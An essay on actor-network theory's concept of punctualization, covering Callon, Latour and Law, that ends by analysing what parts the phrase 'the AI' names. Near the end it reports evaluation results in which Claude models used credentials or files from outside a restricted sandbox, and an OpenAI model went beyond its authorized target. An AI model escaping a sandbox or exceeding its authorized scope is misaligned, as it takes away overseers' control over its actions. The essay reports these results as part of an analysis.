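# Punctualization: how a network of people and machines comes to appear as a single AI actor

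## Actors as networks: the idea and where it came from

Punctualization is the process by which a network comes to count as a single actor and its many parts go unnoticed. The word comes from actor-network theory, an approach in sociology that describes people, machines, texts and organizations as effects of networks made of different kinds of material. In this view, a government, a television set and a university lecturer each exist because many separate things hold together, and each can break down.

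In the English-speaking world, actor-network theory is associated with the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, both of the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation at the École des Mines in Paris, and the British sociologist John Law. Cressman (2009), in *A Brief Overview of Actor-Network Theory*, credits the three with first using its name. *Networks*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, traces the theory to a 1981 paper in which Callon and Latour objected that sociologists change their framework when they turn from a small actor, such as a person, to a large one, such as a state.

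The group began with science. They wanted to know how a scientific result comes to be accepted, and they did not accept that good method alone explains it. Law (1992) summarizes their answer in *Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network*. He argues that a piece of knowledge is the product of a lot of work to fit together test tubes, reagents, microscopes, skilled hands, articles and other scientists, any of which might have failed to fit. He then extends the answer to machines, families, firms and whole economies.

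Law's larger interest is power. When the Soviet Union fell, or when Continental Illinois, a big Chicago bank, failed in 1984, onlookers learned how much had been propping it up. Law wants to explain what propped up such institutions before they fell, too. He therefore refuses to take size or power as a starting point. He treats IBM and a whelk stall as the same kind of thing, and thinks the sociologist's job is to find out how IBM got so much larger.

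### What counts as an actor

In *On actor-network theory*, Latour (1997) argues that the word "actor" misleads English readers because it suggests an individual human being with intentions. He prefers "actant", a term he and Callon took from Algirdas Greimas, a semiotician who studied how stories and other texts produce meaning. Latour defines an actant as "something that acts or to which activity is granted by others". In practice, this means anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a course of action.

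A door hinge is an actant. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) suggests working out what a thing does by imagining the work that people or other things would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to break a hole in the wall and brick it up again, instead of just pushing a door. The hinge contributes the difference between those two amounts of work.

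Hinges do not solve the problem of people leaving doors open behind them. A porter can shut the door, but he may fall asleep. A strong spring also works, but it slams the door, so visitors must learn to pass through quickly and not too close behind one another. A hydraulic closer stores a little energy from each person who opens the door and uses it to shut the door slowly. Each arrangement divides the work differently between people and things and requires different behaviour from the people. Latour's account does not need to assume that the spring wants anything.

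His definition has two halves, and a thing can meet one without the other. A hinge makes a difference whether or not anyone gives it credit. A lucky coin that a gambler thanks for a win has no effect on the dice, so its only activity is what the gambler grants it. Because Latour joins the halves with "or", both the hinge and the coin meet his definition. This works well for describing how people talk and behave, since the gambler will go on carrying the coin, but it is less useful for deciding whether a large assembly of parts really acts as one or merely gets the credit for doing so.

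### What "network" means

Latour's actor-network differs from both an engineer's network, such as a telephone grid, and a sociologist's, such as a circle of friends. An engineer's network has fixed paths and important junctions, and Latour treats it as one possible late stage of an actor-network. Electrification, for example, began as a shifting alliance of many things, only some of which settled into a power grid. Studies of social networks deal only with ties between human beings, while an actor-network also includes ties to and among things.

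Calling an actor a network means explaining it by its connections. In Latour's everyday example, a caller in a telephone booth may stand a metre from the stranger in the next booth and yet be more closely connected to his mother, 6,000 miles away. Connections also shape the things they connect. *Networks* gives the example of a drug molecule, which has different properties in pure form in a laboratory, inside a tablet and in a patient's body, so a drug company is always making the molecule together with some set of surroundings.

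Latour holds that a network has no inside or outside, and that one can ask only whether two things connect. If he is right, nothing in the network itself marks where one system stops and the next begins, so anyone who speaks of "the system" has drawn that boundary themselves.

Latour later regretted the word "network". Latour (1999) complained that with the World Wide Web, everyone believed they knew what a network was, whereas the term had originally meant a series of transformations. In an imagined dialogue in *Reassembling the social* (Latour, 2005), a professor tells a student that "worknet" would be better, because what matters is the work that passes between the parts, and that having connections is not enough.

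### Translation

The theory's name for that work is translation. The standard example is Callon's (1986) *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, which follows three French marine researchers who tried during the 1970s to rebuild the dwindling stock of scallops in St. Brieuc Bay, in Brittany. In Japan they had seen scallops cultivated by a method in which the larvae attach themselves to collectors, fine-netted bags hung in the sea, and grow there out of reach of predators. Nobody knew whether the French species would do the same.

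Callon divides what followed into four overlapping "moments", and they show what the word covers.

In problematization, the researchers described everyone else's situation in a way that made their own project necessary. The fishermen wanted a long-term living, fellow scientists wanted knowledge about a little-studied species, and the scallops, as the researchers put it, needed to survive. All of these depended on whether the larvae anchor.

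Callon calls the next moment interessement, from the Latin for being in between. The researchers placed devices between the allies they wanted and whatever else might claim them. For the larvae, the devices were towlines and nets that kept off starfish, currents and dredges. For the fishermen's representatives, they were meetings and graphs of the falling stock.

Enrolment happens when the allies take up the roles offered to them. This took a lot of adjustment. The researchers tried different depths, moved the lines to where the tidal currents were weakest, and stopped using straw and horsehair, which kept the water from circulating.

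In mobilization, a few individuals come to represent a whole population. In November 1974, about a hundred larvae in the nets were enough to convince colleagues at Brest that the species anchors. Callon compares counting the larvae to counting votes, since in both cases nobody has consulted the wider population.

The arrangement then broke down. In later years the collectors caught no larvae. One Christmas Eve the fishermen dredged a protected area of the bay and took the few scallops that had grown from the first larvae, despite what their representatives had agreed.

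Translation, in Callon's sense, means both moving things from where they were and putting into one's own words what others want, and so becoming their spokesman. The seat belt in Latour's car is an example. The legislator's wish that drivers buckle up first becomes an alarm that no driver can bear for long, and then, in a later design, a belt that straps the driver in when the door closes. Each step changes both the form of the wish and the driver's behavior. A translation can also be undone, as when Latour has a mechanic disconnect the sensor.

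Law concludes from this that translation makes it possible for one thing to stand for another, and in particular for an actor to stand for a network, which is the consequence that matters most for punctualization. The three researchers at Brest stood for larvae, fishermen and colleagues, and for a while nobody needed to examine the network they represented.

### One vocabulary for people and things

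Callon writes that the larvae "refuse" to enter the collectors, and that both the fishermen and the scallops betray their spokesmen. He is following his rule of generalized symmetry, which requires the observer to describe humans and nonhumans in the same terms. The rule extends an earlier one from the sociologist David Bloor, which requires the same kind of explanation for each side of a scientific dispute.

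Callon objected that sociologists of science had grown used to treating claims about nature as open to doubt while treating their own claims about society, such as those about classes and interests, as settled. Since sociologists disagree among themselves at least as much as biologists do, he saw no justification for using claims about society to explain claims about nature.

Law illustrates the rule with a lecture in which he stands on a stage, facing rows of students, with an overhead projector. The projector and the shape of the room both amplify what he says and give the students little chance to answer back. Someone giving a symmetrical account of why the students sit and take notes would include the projector, the lecturer's reputation and the students' habits, and only then use evidence to decide which matters more. Law rejects both the general claim that machines drive human relations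 and the general claim that human relations drive machines.

Law calls the rule an analytical stance, not an ethical one, and says that people keep the rights and duties we ordinarily accord them. The rule does not claim that scallops have wishes, or that people are no more than equipment. Callon is more modest still about his vocabulary, which he regards as no more and no less valid than others an observer might choose. The scallop study supports this limited claim by showing that one set of words can tell the whole story without confusion. It could not show that larvae negotiate, because the choice of words came before the observations.

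This evenness has a drawback. Latour concedes that one could fairly criticize actor-network theory for its "complete indifference" to providing a model of human competence. The theory has no account of what an intention is or what a thing would need in order to have one. It is good for listing a composite's parts and the work that joins them, but it doesn't provide a way to determine whether the composite has goals.

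### Why the network shows only sometimes

Law argues that "an actor is also, always, a network", the idea that gives the theory its name. Without his computer, colleagues, office, books, desk and telephone, he says, he would no longer be a sociologist who writes papers and gives lectures. He does not deny that people have bodies and an inner life, but he argues that activities such as thinking, writing and earning happen in networks that run through the body and beyond it.

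The experiment is more persuasive for some attributes than for others. Being a sociologist clearly depends on colleagues and books, but it is less clear that being able to want something depends on them in the same way. Law's list doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of attribute.

If every actor is a network, it is odd that people rarely notice. Law asks why we are "sometimes but only sometimes" aware of the networks behind an actor, and gives three cases.

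For most people most of the time, a television is a single object with few apparent parts. When it breaks down, it becomes a collection of electronic components and people who might be able to fix it, both for its owner and even more so for the repairer.

The bank was the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which regulators shut down in 1991. The average small business had seen it as a well-organized place to deposit and withdraw money. After the collapse it became a tangle of questionable and partly criminal transactions, especially for the fraud investigators who had to trace them.

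The third case is the human body. A healthy person is hardly aware of its workings. When that person falls ill, the body appears instead as a set of processes, drugs, instruments and medical interventions, and the physician sees more of these than the patient does.

In these examples, how a thing appears depends on whether it is working and on who is looking. A repairer and a viewer may see the same television quite differently at the same moment. Law explains that when a network acts as a single block, it disappears from view, and we see only the action and its seemingly simple author. He admits that this starting point is close to a tautology.

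The bank does not fit as neatly as the other two. A working television's components do work together to produce a picture, so its owner can think of it as one thing without making a mistake that matters. BCCI's customers were right that they could deposit and withdraw money at the counter, but badly wrong about what went on behind it. The transactions that investigators later pieced together were already happening while the bank looked sound. So something can look like a single thing because its parts work together or because the observer sees so little of them, and a customer at the counter may not be able to tell which.

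Callon defines punctualization, in a 1991 paper that Cressman quotes, as converting an entire network into a single point in another network. A computer, for example, is a complicated assembly, but it is also one node among many in a file-sharing network. Treating it as a single node is useful because the network's users could not get anything done if they had to think about the insides of every machine. The simplification is provisional, and Law stresses that it can always degenerate into a failing network.

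### Two meanings of "black box"

Writers on technology often call such a simplified thing a black box. Cressman reports that the term came from information science, where it was a way to reduce a complex device to its inputs and outputs. In actor-network theory, black-boxing means making many parts act as one, so that users attend only to what goes in and what comes out. These parts include people and institutions. A working television depends on broadcasters, repairers and an electricity supply as well as its components.

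In machine learning, "black box" usually has a different meaning. It refers to a model whose internal computation is hard to interpret, typically a large neural network. Engineers may be able to see every one of the network's numerical settings and still be unable to say why it produced a particular answer.

Black-boxing and opacity can occur separately. A person adding up a bill treats a pocket calculator as a black box, yet an electronics student can learn exactly how it works. A neural network in the middle of a troubled experiment is opaque, but the researchers arguing over its training data and restarting it every few hours have not black-boxed it. A breakdown is often enough to open a black-boxed network, because somebody has to find the part that failed, but it does not make an opaque model any easier to understand. Interpreting every computation inside a model, in turn, would reveal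 nothing about the company, the data suppliers or the users around it.

People now speak of "the AI" as one thing that gives an answer, writes a program or breaks a rule, much as BCCI's customers spoke of the bank. This unity may be only a way of speaking, or the network may produce it.

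## How many parts come to act as one and get one name

A network holds together when its parts act as one, whatever people say about them. Attribution is a separate process, in which people say that one actor did what the whole network did. Actor-network theorists describe both, often within a few pages of each other, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

### Tying the parts to one another

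In *Science in Action*, Latour (1987) treats holding the parts together as a practical problem for inventors. An inventor needs other people to take up a machine and leave it more or less alone, because a machine that every buyer rebuilds does not spread as one machine. Latour thinks getting people interested is much easier than getting them to leave the machine alone.

Rudolf Diesel, for example, easily interested MAN, a German firm that built steam engines. MAN gave him money, workshops and assistants in Augsburg. Diesel contributed Sadi Carnot's theory of heat, a design for an engine that would burn any fuel at very high pressure, and the prospect of a huge market. These things did not yet work together. When Diesel tested the engine, it would not complete a stroke. Kerosene was the only fuel that ignited, and it did so erratically. To ignite it reliably, he needed a constant mixture of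 fuel and air, which required powerful pumps and sturdy valves. These made the engine so large and expensive that he had to give up the mass market. Fixing one connection strained another. If he had failed altogether, MAN would have kept building steam engines and the assistants would have moved to other jobs.

Details that look trivial can therefore decide whether the whole project succeeds. George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, had set out to persuade everyone "from 6 to 96" to take photographs, but the coating on his paper film blistered, and public enthusiasm could not make up for bad pictures. Celluloid fixed the blistering, but Eastman then needed new machines to make it in long strips.

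Latour's answer is to tie the parts to one another so that a person no longer has to hold them. A woman who grinds corn with a pestle can do more than with her bare hands, but the pestle works only when she moves it. If she fixes the grinder to a wooden frame and the frame to sails, she has a windmill, in which the wind moves the sails, which move the frame, which moves the grinder. Latour calls the pestle a tool and the mill a machine.

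The wind is the least dependable part of a mill. It changes direction, and a strong gust can tear off the sails. Millwrights dealt with this by separating the sails from the tower, so that the top of the mill could turn. This required more cranks and a complicated set of wheels, but the extra parts made the mill harder to break up because they absorbed a disturbance that would otherwise have wrecked it. Latour also includes the villagers in the machine. They have to bring their corn to the miller, and if some of them go on grinding at home, a law against it or a change in taste can bring them back.

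A more complex arrangement needs more upkeep, since somebody has to watch the sails, mend them and enforce the law. Latour's next step is to have the parts regulate one another. In the early steam engine that Thomas Newcomen designed for pumping water out of mines, steam condensed inside a cylinder and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston. A worker then opened a valve to let in fresh steam, and closed it when the piston had returned. Someone (a tired, lazy boy, according to the story) connected the piston to the valve with a cam, a shaped piece that turns one movement into another. From then on the piston opened and closed the valve. It did this better than the worker because the steam had to be timed to the piston's position, and now the steam came later if the engine slowed down.

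A person can be one of the parts checked in this way. Latour reports that in early British cotton mills, the machines turned any lapse in a worker's attention into an obvious disruption instead of a small flaw he could hide, and the disruption reduced his piecework earnings. The machine, the pay system and the worker thus checked one another without a supervisor at every spindle.

Latour admits that he has been using the term "black box" too loosely, and defines it more strictly as existing when "many elements are made to act as one". He compares two cameras. Semi-professional photographers of the nineteenth century opened their cameras, coated their own plates, developed them and made their own paper. Their camera came to pieces with every photograph, and other people could take over any of the pieces. The automatic Kodak had more parts and a much larger commercial organization behind it,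 but its owner could not open it without spoiling it. Latour concludes that the number of parts matters less than whether they work as a whole.

At the start of the same book, Latour uses the older sense of the term, in which only inputs and outputs count. He moves without much comment from that definition, which is about the observer's ignorance, to the new one, which is about what the parts do. The Kodak satisfies both, since the camera worked as one piece and its owner knew little about its insides. The windmill is better evidence for the claim about the parts because it includes a disturbance. When the wind shifts, the mill either turns and keeps grinding or it doesn't, regardless of how anyone talks about it.

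All of these stories are about machines that ended up working, told by someone who already knew the outcome. They are good evidence that interlocking parts can produce a durable whole, but Latour gives no measure of how much interlocking is enough.

### When outsiders can rely on a network

Callon asked a similar question about larger things, such as industries and scientific fields, in *Techno-economic networks and irreversibility*, an essay in Law's collection *A Sociology of Monsters* (1991). He argued that a network becomes a black box for other networks when it is both strongly convergent and hard to reverse.

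Convergence has two components. One is alignment, the extent to which the members of a network accept the roles they give one another. If dealers fit a manufacturer's idea of them, and customers fit the dealers' idea of them, then the manufacturer has in effect defined the customers too. Two manufacturers who picture the customer in the same way are also aligned. A worker who refuses the role a machine assigns him reduces alignment, as does a borrower who rejects the conditions of a loan.

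The other component is coordination, by which Callon means rules. They settle who can count as an actor, which works belong to which author, and who may speak on whose behalf. Every network is subject to general rules such as contract law, but a strongly coordinated one also has local rules, like the technical norms that a few producers and users share. Rules limit the moves open to anyone, which makes the network's behaviour easier to predict.

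Callon gives the example of a company where an angry client calls a salesperson, who knows at once which engineer to call and how to describe the fault so that the engineer can work on it. The salesperson can also put the problem to a research scientist in suitable terms and get usable advice back. These people do different jobs and need not share a vocabulary. Callon compares the extreme case to a Tower of Babel in which everyone speaks a private language that everyone else understands. He thinks real networks approach this limit only after long investment.

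Callon also uses convergence to give networks a boundary, which Latour's networks lack. He proposes that an element lies outside a network if adding it would weaken alignment and coordination. To measure this, he would count how often a particular definition of the actors and their relations appears in the network's texts, including manuals, patents, contracts and other written traces.

The proposed test measures agreement among descriptions, which can differ from what the parts do. That weakens its appeal, which is that it would let us find the boundary instead of merely drawing it. A bank's brochures, contracts and customers can all describe it the same way while its managers do something else, as happened at BCCI. And a steam engine's piston keeps time with its valve whether or not anyone has written about it. Callon could reply that a machine's design contains instructions that an observer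 can put into words. But those words would have to match what the machine does, and counting them would not show whether they do.

An arrangement meets Callon's other condition, irreversibility, to the extent that people cannot go back to when it was one option among several, and to the extent that it shapes what they do next. Irreversibility grows with the number and variety of ties, because changing one element then means changing the others. Training strengthens it, since a skilled machinist cannot work without his machine and the firm that owns the machine needs people with his training. Standards strengthen it further. A strict plug standard, for example, excludes every appliance that does not fit and makes the next purchase easy to predict. Callon adds that all arrangements remain reversible in principle, however secure they look.

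Once a network scores high on both counts, outsiders can predict what it will do without knowing its circumstances, and can punctualize it. Callon's example is the microcomputer industry, which an analyst can for some purposes treat as a box that takes in specified materials and produces a machine with known characteristics. Punctualized networks can then join into a larger network, which outsiders may again treat as a single point, and so on without limit. Callon thinks this is how small social arrangements build up into very large ones. The process can also reverse, sometimes catastrophically, as when a market collapses or a scientific specialty breaks apart.

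This reliability leads to what Callon calls a paradox. In a completely convergent and irreversible network, the members have precise objectives and good information but no choice about what to do, because the network holds them in place. People act deliberately only where information is incomplete and unevenly spread. So members behave less like actors as their network behaves more dependably as one. Callon turns to authorship to decide whether the whole network counts as an actor.

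### Who gets the credit

Callon distinguishes actors from intermediaries, which are anything that passes between actors and defines the relation between them, such as an article, a machine, a trained person or a sum of money. He argues that an actor is an intermediary that people regard as an author. Science and commerce mark authorship, for example with signatures on articles and trademarks on products, and people can dispute who is credited as the author.

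Callon tests the distinction on a nuclear power station, in which graphite rods, turbines, operators, control boards and engineers regulate one another. The station turns fuel, water, skills and bills into electricity, local taxes and waste. It plainly holds together, but Callon asks whether it is an actor if all it does is convert known inputs into programmed outputs. His answer is "yes but only sometimes". Much of the time people see the station as a link in a chain from the user of electricity to the generating company and the officials who planned it, and they credit or blame somebody behind the station. At other times, when they doubt its safety or the concentration of its operators, they treat the station itself as the source of what happens.

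After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, when fallout contaminated reindeer in Lapland and sheep in Wales, the plant became an actor, and people talked about technology more as an autonomous, uncontrolled force and less as a tool. Callon says that quite small changes can cause such a switch, and that it comes down to "where the buck stops". Spinuzzi (2005), in *Reading Roundup*, a set of notes on Callon's work, takes this to mean that whether something counts as an actor depends on what one is trying to study. Callon calls the question empirical. Both descriptions fit. An observer can find out where particular people stop when they look for an author, though this is a fact much more about those people than about the reactor, and people with different purposes stop in different places.

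Latour distinguishes the two processes more sharply than Callon does. He calls recruiting allies and joining them together the primary mechanism, and the later division of credit the secondary mechanism, which he says might have no relation to the primary one.

His example is the prevention of infection in surgery. The English surgeon Joseph Lister read Louis Pasteur on fermentation, guessed that wounds became infected in a similar way, and after years of trials arrived at antisepsis (killing germs) and asepsis (keeping them out of a wound). Lister can be credited with everything, since Pasteur never made the method work in a hospital, or only with developing what Pasteur had already found, and Lister himself credited Pasteur in his lectures. Other surgeons had made the same connection before him, and many more worked with or against him before the method became routine. The facts about who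 did what hardly change between these accounts, but the person credited with the achievement does.

Latour also explains why the credit usually ends up with so few people. An inventor has to bring in as many allies as possible and compromise with all of them to build something, but to receive the credit he has to reduce the number of people who appear to have mattered. Pasteur followed the wishes of officials, engineers and firms to extend his laboratory, while working to make them all look as though they were applying his ideas. Success does not settle who deserves the credit. The American Navy helped Elmer Sperry turn a vague sketch into a working gyrocompass, and each could claim to have been the driving force.

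Napoleon at the battle of Borodino, in 1812, is the extreme case. Latour describes half a million people on the field taking initiatives, mixing up commands, ignoring orders, running away or dying bravely, while Napoleon could not see all of it from his hill. Afterwards his own soldiers, the Tsar, the Russian commander Kutuzov, the people of Paris and the historians all agreed that he was responsible for the victory, which later turned out to be a defeat. Latour says the relation between what Napoleon did and what everyone else did is too complicated for a sentence in which one man had the power and the rest obeyed, though he does not say that Napoleon made no difference. The example shows that almost everyone can credit one person with an event that was very disorderly. The army must still have had some unity, or it could not have fought the battle.

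According to Latour, people who want to credit a single author often do so by reducing his contribution to an idea. Thousands of people worked on the diesel engine, so they say that Diesel "had the idea" and everyone else developed it. Latour objects that this account works only if they attribute enormous powers to the idea.

The opposite correction is to give the credit to the whole. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of *Pandora's Hope* (1999), Latour writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies", and that Boeing 747s do not fly either, because airlines do. A bomber needs crews, fuel, mechanics, runways and launch orders, and flying belongs to all of them together. He objects for the same reason to headlines such as "Man flies". People may cast one participant as the prime mover, but the action still needs the others. (Latour holds that such an association can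 also acquire goals that its members did not have, which is a stronger claim.)

The remark is right about missions but less convincing about lift. An aircraft moves through the air because of the shape of its wings and the thrust of its engines. Only an organization can bomb a city or run a service to São Paulo. Which of these "flying" means depends on the question being asked. The remark also still credits flying to a single actor. "The U.S. Air Force" names a huge assembly, and someone as strict as Latour could go on to say that air forces do not fly because states with taxpayers do.

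### Law's conditional

Law connects the two processes when he writes that a network acting as a single block disappears behind its "seemingly simple author". In his account, the parts act as one, they drop out of sight, and people name an author in their place.

According to the sentence, if a network acts as a block, people will see it as a simple author. It doesn't follow that whatever people see as a simple author acted as a block, although that inference is tempting in daily life. For example, the attribution of Borodino to Napoleon would be a bad reason to think that his army moved as one.

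Even when a network works as Law describes, its dropping out of sight does not fully explain why people see it as an author. When a nuclear power station runs to plan, it acts as a block and its turbines and operators go unnoticed, but people then tend to credit the company behind it. The station became an author in its own right when something went wrong. Law's television does the opposite, turning from one object into many components when it breaks. The difference seems to depend on how close people are to the fault. A repairer has to find the component that failed, while a farmer in Wales has no access to the reactor hall and has good reason to treat the plant as one thing that did him harm. A breakdown can therefore make a network look like many parts to those who investigate it and like a single culprit to those who only suffer the effects.

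Law is more convincing when he explains that people lose sight of the parts because nobody can follow the connections of everything they use. He adds that the patterns people can punctualize are often widely performed ones, such as a standard device, a familiar form of contract or an established office routine, and that anyone building something new can use them as ready-made packages.

### Seven steps, and back again

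*A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* describes seven steps by which scattered parts become a single point, and calls the whole sequence reversible black-boxing. Latour's example is an overhead projector. He describes only how it breaks down, so the reader has to infer how it was made from his labels for the steps.

1. Disinterest. The glass, the bulb, the lens and the lecturer have nothing to do with one another.
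2. Interest, which Latour explains as interruption, detour and enlistment. A lecturer finds that the back rows cannot read her drawings. She breaks off to look for a remedy and brings in a lamp and a lens.
3. Composition of a new goal. She had wanted to explain something aloud, and now she wants to show it on a wall.
4. Obligatory passage point. Her colleagues start to prepare their talks on transparent sheets, and can no longer give them without the lamp and lens.
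5. Alignment. Manufacturers match the lens to the sheets and the bulb to the socket in the wall.
6. Black-boxing. The parts sit in one casing and work together at the press of one switch.
7. Punctualization. The projector is one item among the furniture of the lecture room, and after a while nobody gives it a thought.

Latour begins after the parts have come to act as one, with a projector that everyone in a lecture takes for granted. When it stops working, people notice it. Repairers gather round, adjust a lens and tighten a bulb, and the projector turns out to have several parts, each with its own job. In a few moments it has gone from no parts to one part to many. The room's attention then shifts to the people around the projector, who are working through a practised series of gestures.

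How far back a breakdown takes the projector depends on how serious it is. A dead bulb takes it back to step six, where someone replaces one part and the rest carry on. A more serious fault may reveal that the parts do not fit one another, which returns them to step four. Going back further makes the history of how people brought the parts together visible again, until at step one each part is free of the others. Latour asks his readers to imagine sending each object in their own room back to step one, the wood to its forest and the stone to its quarry.

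Computers can also come to be treated as single things. Latour describes a visiting programmer, John Whittaker, who switched on an Eclipse MV/8000 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in October 1985 and looked at a picture of DNA without thinking about the machine. In 1980 the same design was a mass of cables and chips in a Massachusetts basement, where dozens of engineers, using two other computers, were trying to make it run for more than a few seconds. The finished machine still partly depended on its makers, and a maintenance man came every week to fix small problems. Without his visits, Whittaker would presumably have had to think about the machine sooner or later.

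The seven steps are a scheme for describing cases, and Latour offers no evidence that every artifact passes through all of them in this order. He treats black-boxing and punctualization as separate steps, the sixth and seventh. At step six, several agents work together. At step seven, in routine use, there is only one. The casing and wiring account for step six, but step seven also needs an audience that is busy with something else. The working projector gets no credit, since the students thank the lecturer, whereas Law's sentence ends with an author.

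### One without the other

None of these writers draws the table below. It is a reading of their texts, with cases that all come from them.

| | People name one author | People name no agreed author |
|---|---|---|
| **The parts act as one** | The Kodak camera | Asepsis in surgery, while the credit was in dispute |
| **The parts do not act as one** | Napoleon's army at Borodino | Diesel's first engine |

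Eastman's advertising promised customers, "You press the button, we do the rest", and they accepted the offer. The "we" included chemists, film coaters, machine builders and dealers. Latour recalls the French version, "Clic, clac, merci Kodak", which credits all their work to Kodak. The attribution was fair enough, because the camera and the services behind it did work as one for the person who bought it.

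Surgeons all over the world could follow the settled routine of asepsis while others were still arguing about who should get credit for it. This example is less tidy than the camera, because a hospital routine holds together more loosely than a sealed box. Latour also allows that everyone may finally agree to credit Lister, with some help from Pasteur. If they do, asepsis moves one cell to the left, but surgery does not change.

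One man got the credit for what the army at Borodino did, but the army was far less unified than that implies. The scallop researchers of St. Brieuc Bay were in a similar position for a while, when they spoke for larvae and fishermen who later stopped acting as the researchers had said they would. Diesel's first engine was not yet unified either, and although everyone knew the plan was his, the engine had not yet done anything that he or anyone else could take credit for.

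To find out whether parts act as one, an observer can disturb some of them and see whether the others compensate, as the mill does when the wind changes. Signatures, trademarks, headlines and court records can show whom people regard as the author, but even a large collection of them can't replace that test.

The two processes can still affect each other. Callon counts the rules of authorship among the things that coordinate a network, so in his account naming an author can help hold the network together. Scientists fight over the order of names on an article, and that order then influences who gets cited. A company that trades under one name has to answer complaints made against that name, which gives its sales staff a reason to find the right engineer. Latour's secondary mechanism has a similar effect, since Pasteur's standing as the source of the whole movement presumably made the next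 ally easier to recruit. When people treat a loose collection as one author for long enough, and hold it to what that author promised, its members may start to act more like a single author.

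## The parts behind the phrase "the AI"

Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, wrote about his tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing. He asked Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, to turn the keyboard into a game console, though he knew of no public instructions for this. By his account, Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps, found out how to change each key's colour and detect movements of the knob and joystick, and wrote six games.

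Fable is the subject of all those verbs. Elsewhere in the post Mollick calls it "the new model" and "the AI", and he also writes that "AI has gotten so good", meaning a whole industry's products. Readers follow him easily, but a sentence like "the AI wrote the games" covers many parts and leaves most of them out.

### From request to result

Much of the work was done before Mollick typed anything. Anthropic had trained the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes in response to an input, on a huge body of text and code by other people. Whatever information the model already had about USB devices and small games came from that material. Human raters and other models then scored its answers, and further training on those scores taught it to follow requests and to answer as one consistent character named Claude.

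Mollick's request reached the weights along with other text. AI products usually put a system prompt before the request, which sets out the model's role, its limits and the tools it can use. The writer of this prompt may be the company or an operator, a business that builds its own product on the company's model. Computers that the company owns or rents then run an instance, which is one copy of the model with its own context (the text in front of it).

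A model on its own only produces text, so the scaffold has to open an app's code for it. When the model's text contains a request for a tool, the scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the context and has the model continue. ARC Prize (2026), a foundation that runs puzzle tests for AI, describes such a loop in an entry that won one of its prizes with a small model. The model reasons, calls helper functions, runs code, takes an action in the game, gets the result and starts again. A similar loop presumably produced Mollick's games, with the apps' code and the error messages from failed attempts supplying information that the weights did not contain.

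A long job can become too long for the context, so a scaffold may also have a memory, such as a file of notes or a running summary. For a large job, the scaffold may start several instances in parallel, perhaps one for each game, and combine their work. Safety classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous uses, can stop a request. Mollick chose the task and judged that the games were fun. He writes that Fable did it "without any help", which is a fair description of the conversation, since he gave it a single prompt.

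Donta, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI*, add organizational practices, regulation and social norms to the list, which they think also help produce what such systems do. Such a list has no natural end, just as Latour's remark that the Air Force flies could be extended to the taxpayers. For any one sentence, though, an observer can ask which parts would have changed the result if replaced. Using a different electricity supplier would have produced the same six games, but using a weaker scaffold might have produced none.

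### Seven things the phrase can name

People use "the AI" for several of these parts and for combinations of them, and a claim that is true in one of these senses is often false in another.

| What "the AI" names | A claim that is true of it | Where the same claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | They stay the same from one conversation to the next | An instance, whose context grows with every message |
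| One instance | It has read the code of Mollick's keyboard apps | The other copies running at that moment |
| The trained character | It has kept its name through many releases | The weights, which change with each release |
| The scaffolded agent | It can run a program and see what happens | The weights, which only produce text |
| A group of agents | It planned, wrote and reviewed a program | Any one member, if each did a single job |
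| The company | It decides who gets access | The model, which has no say in this |
| The industry | It produces better models every year | Any one model, which its maker may never update |

Product names don't distinguish the parts behind "the AI." Anthropic sells one underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable, the widely available version, has stricter safeguards. Its classifiers block most biology research and tasks such as writing software exploits. Older models answer the blocked requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, so a customer who talks only to "Fable" may receive answers from three models. If that customer complains that the AI refuses to help with penetration testing, the complaint is true of the product but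 may not be true of the underlying model.

The character's name, Claude, covers even more, because several models share it. Anthropic put several of them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and most of the tasks were impossible to solve without getting out of it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Nobody can check the claim "Claude breaks out of sandboxes" unless it specifies a version.

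Even a version number may not identify exactly which model was tested. The commentator thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, which was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. METR's findings apply to the early version and may not fully carry over to the released one.

OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra makes a similar distinction. In a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target, the company reports that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", against 0% for Astra. The tested version of Sol lacked some of the parts that the customers' version had, so the 48% doesn't measure how often the product would have done the same.

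### Which of them gets the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzle games that ARC Prize uses to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar situations. People can solve every game, though nobody tells players the rules or the goal. At each step an AI receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, and has to find out the rest by acting.

The scoring rewards economy. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a level depends on *h*, the number of actions in a human baseline, and *a*, the number the AI took:

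$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score. An AI that forgets what it learned and has to explore again loses most of the credit, even if it eventually wins.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games and the model were the same, but the harness differed. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the visible notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts the record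 of a long game so it still fits in the context.

The headline scores also come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts, so the full results are more informative.

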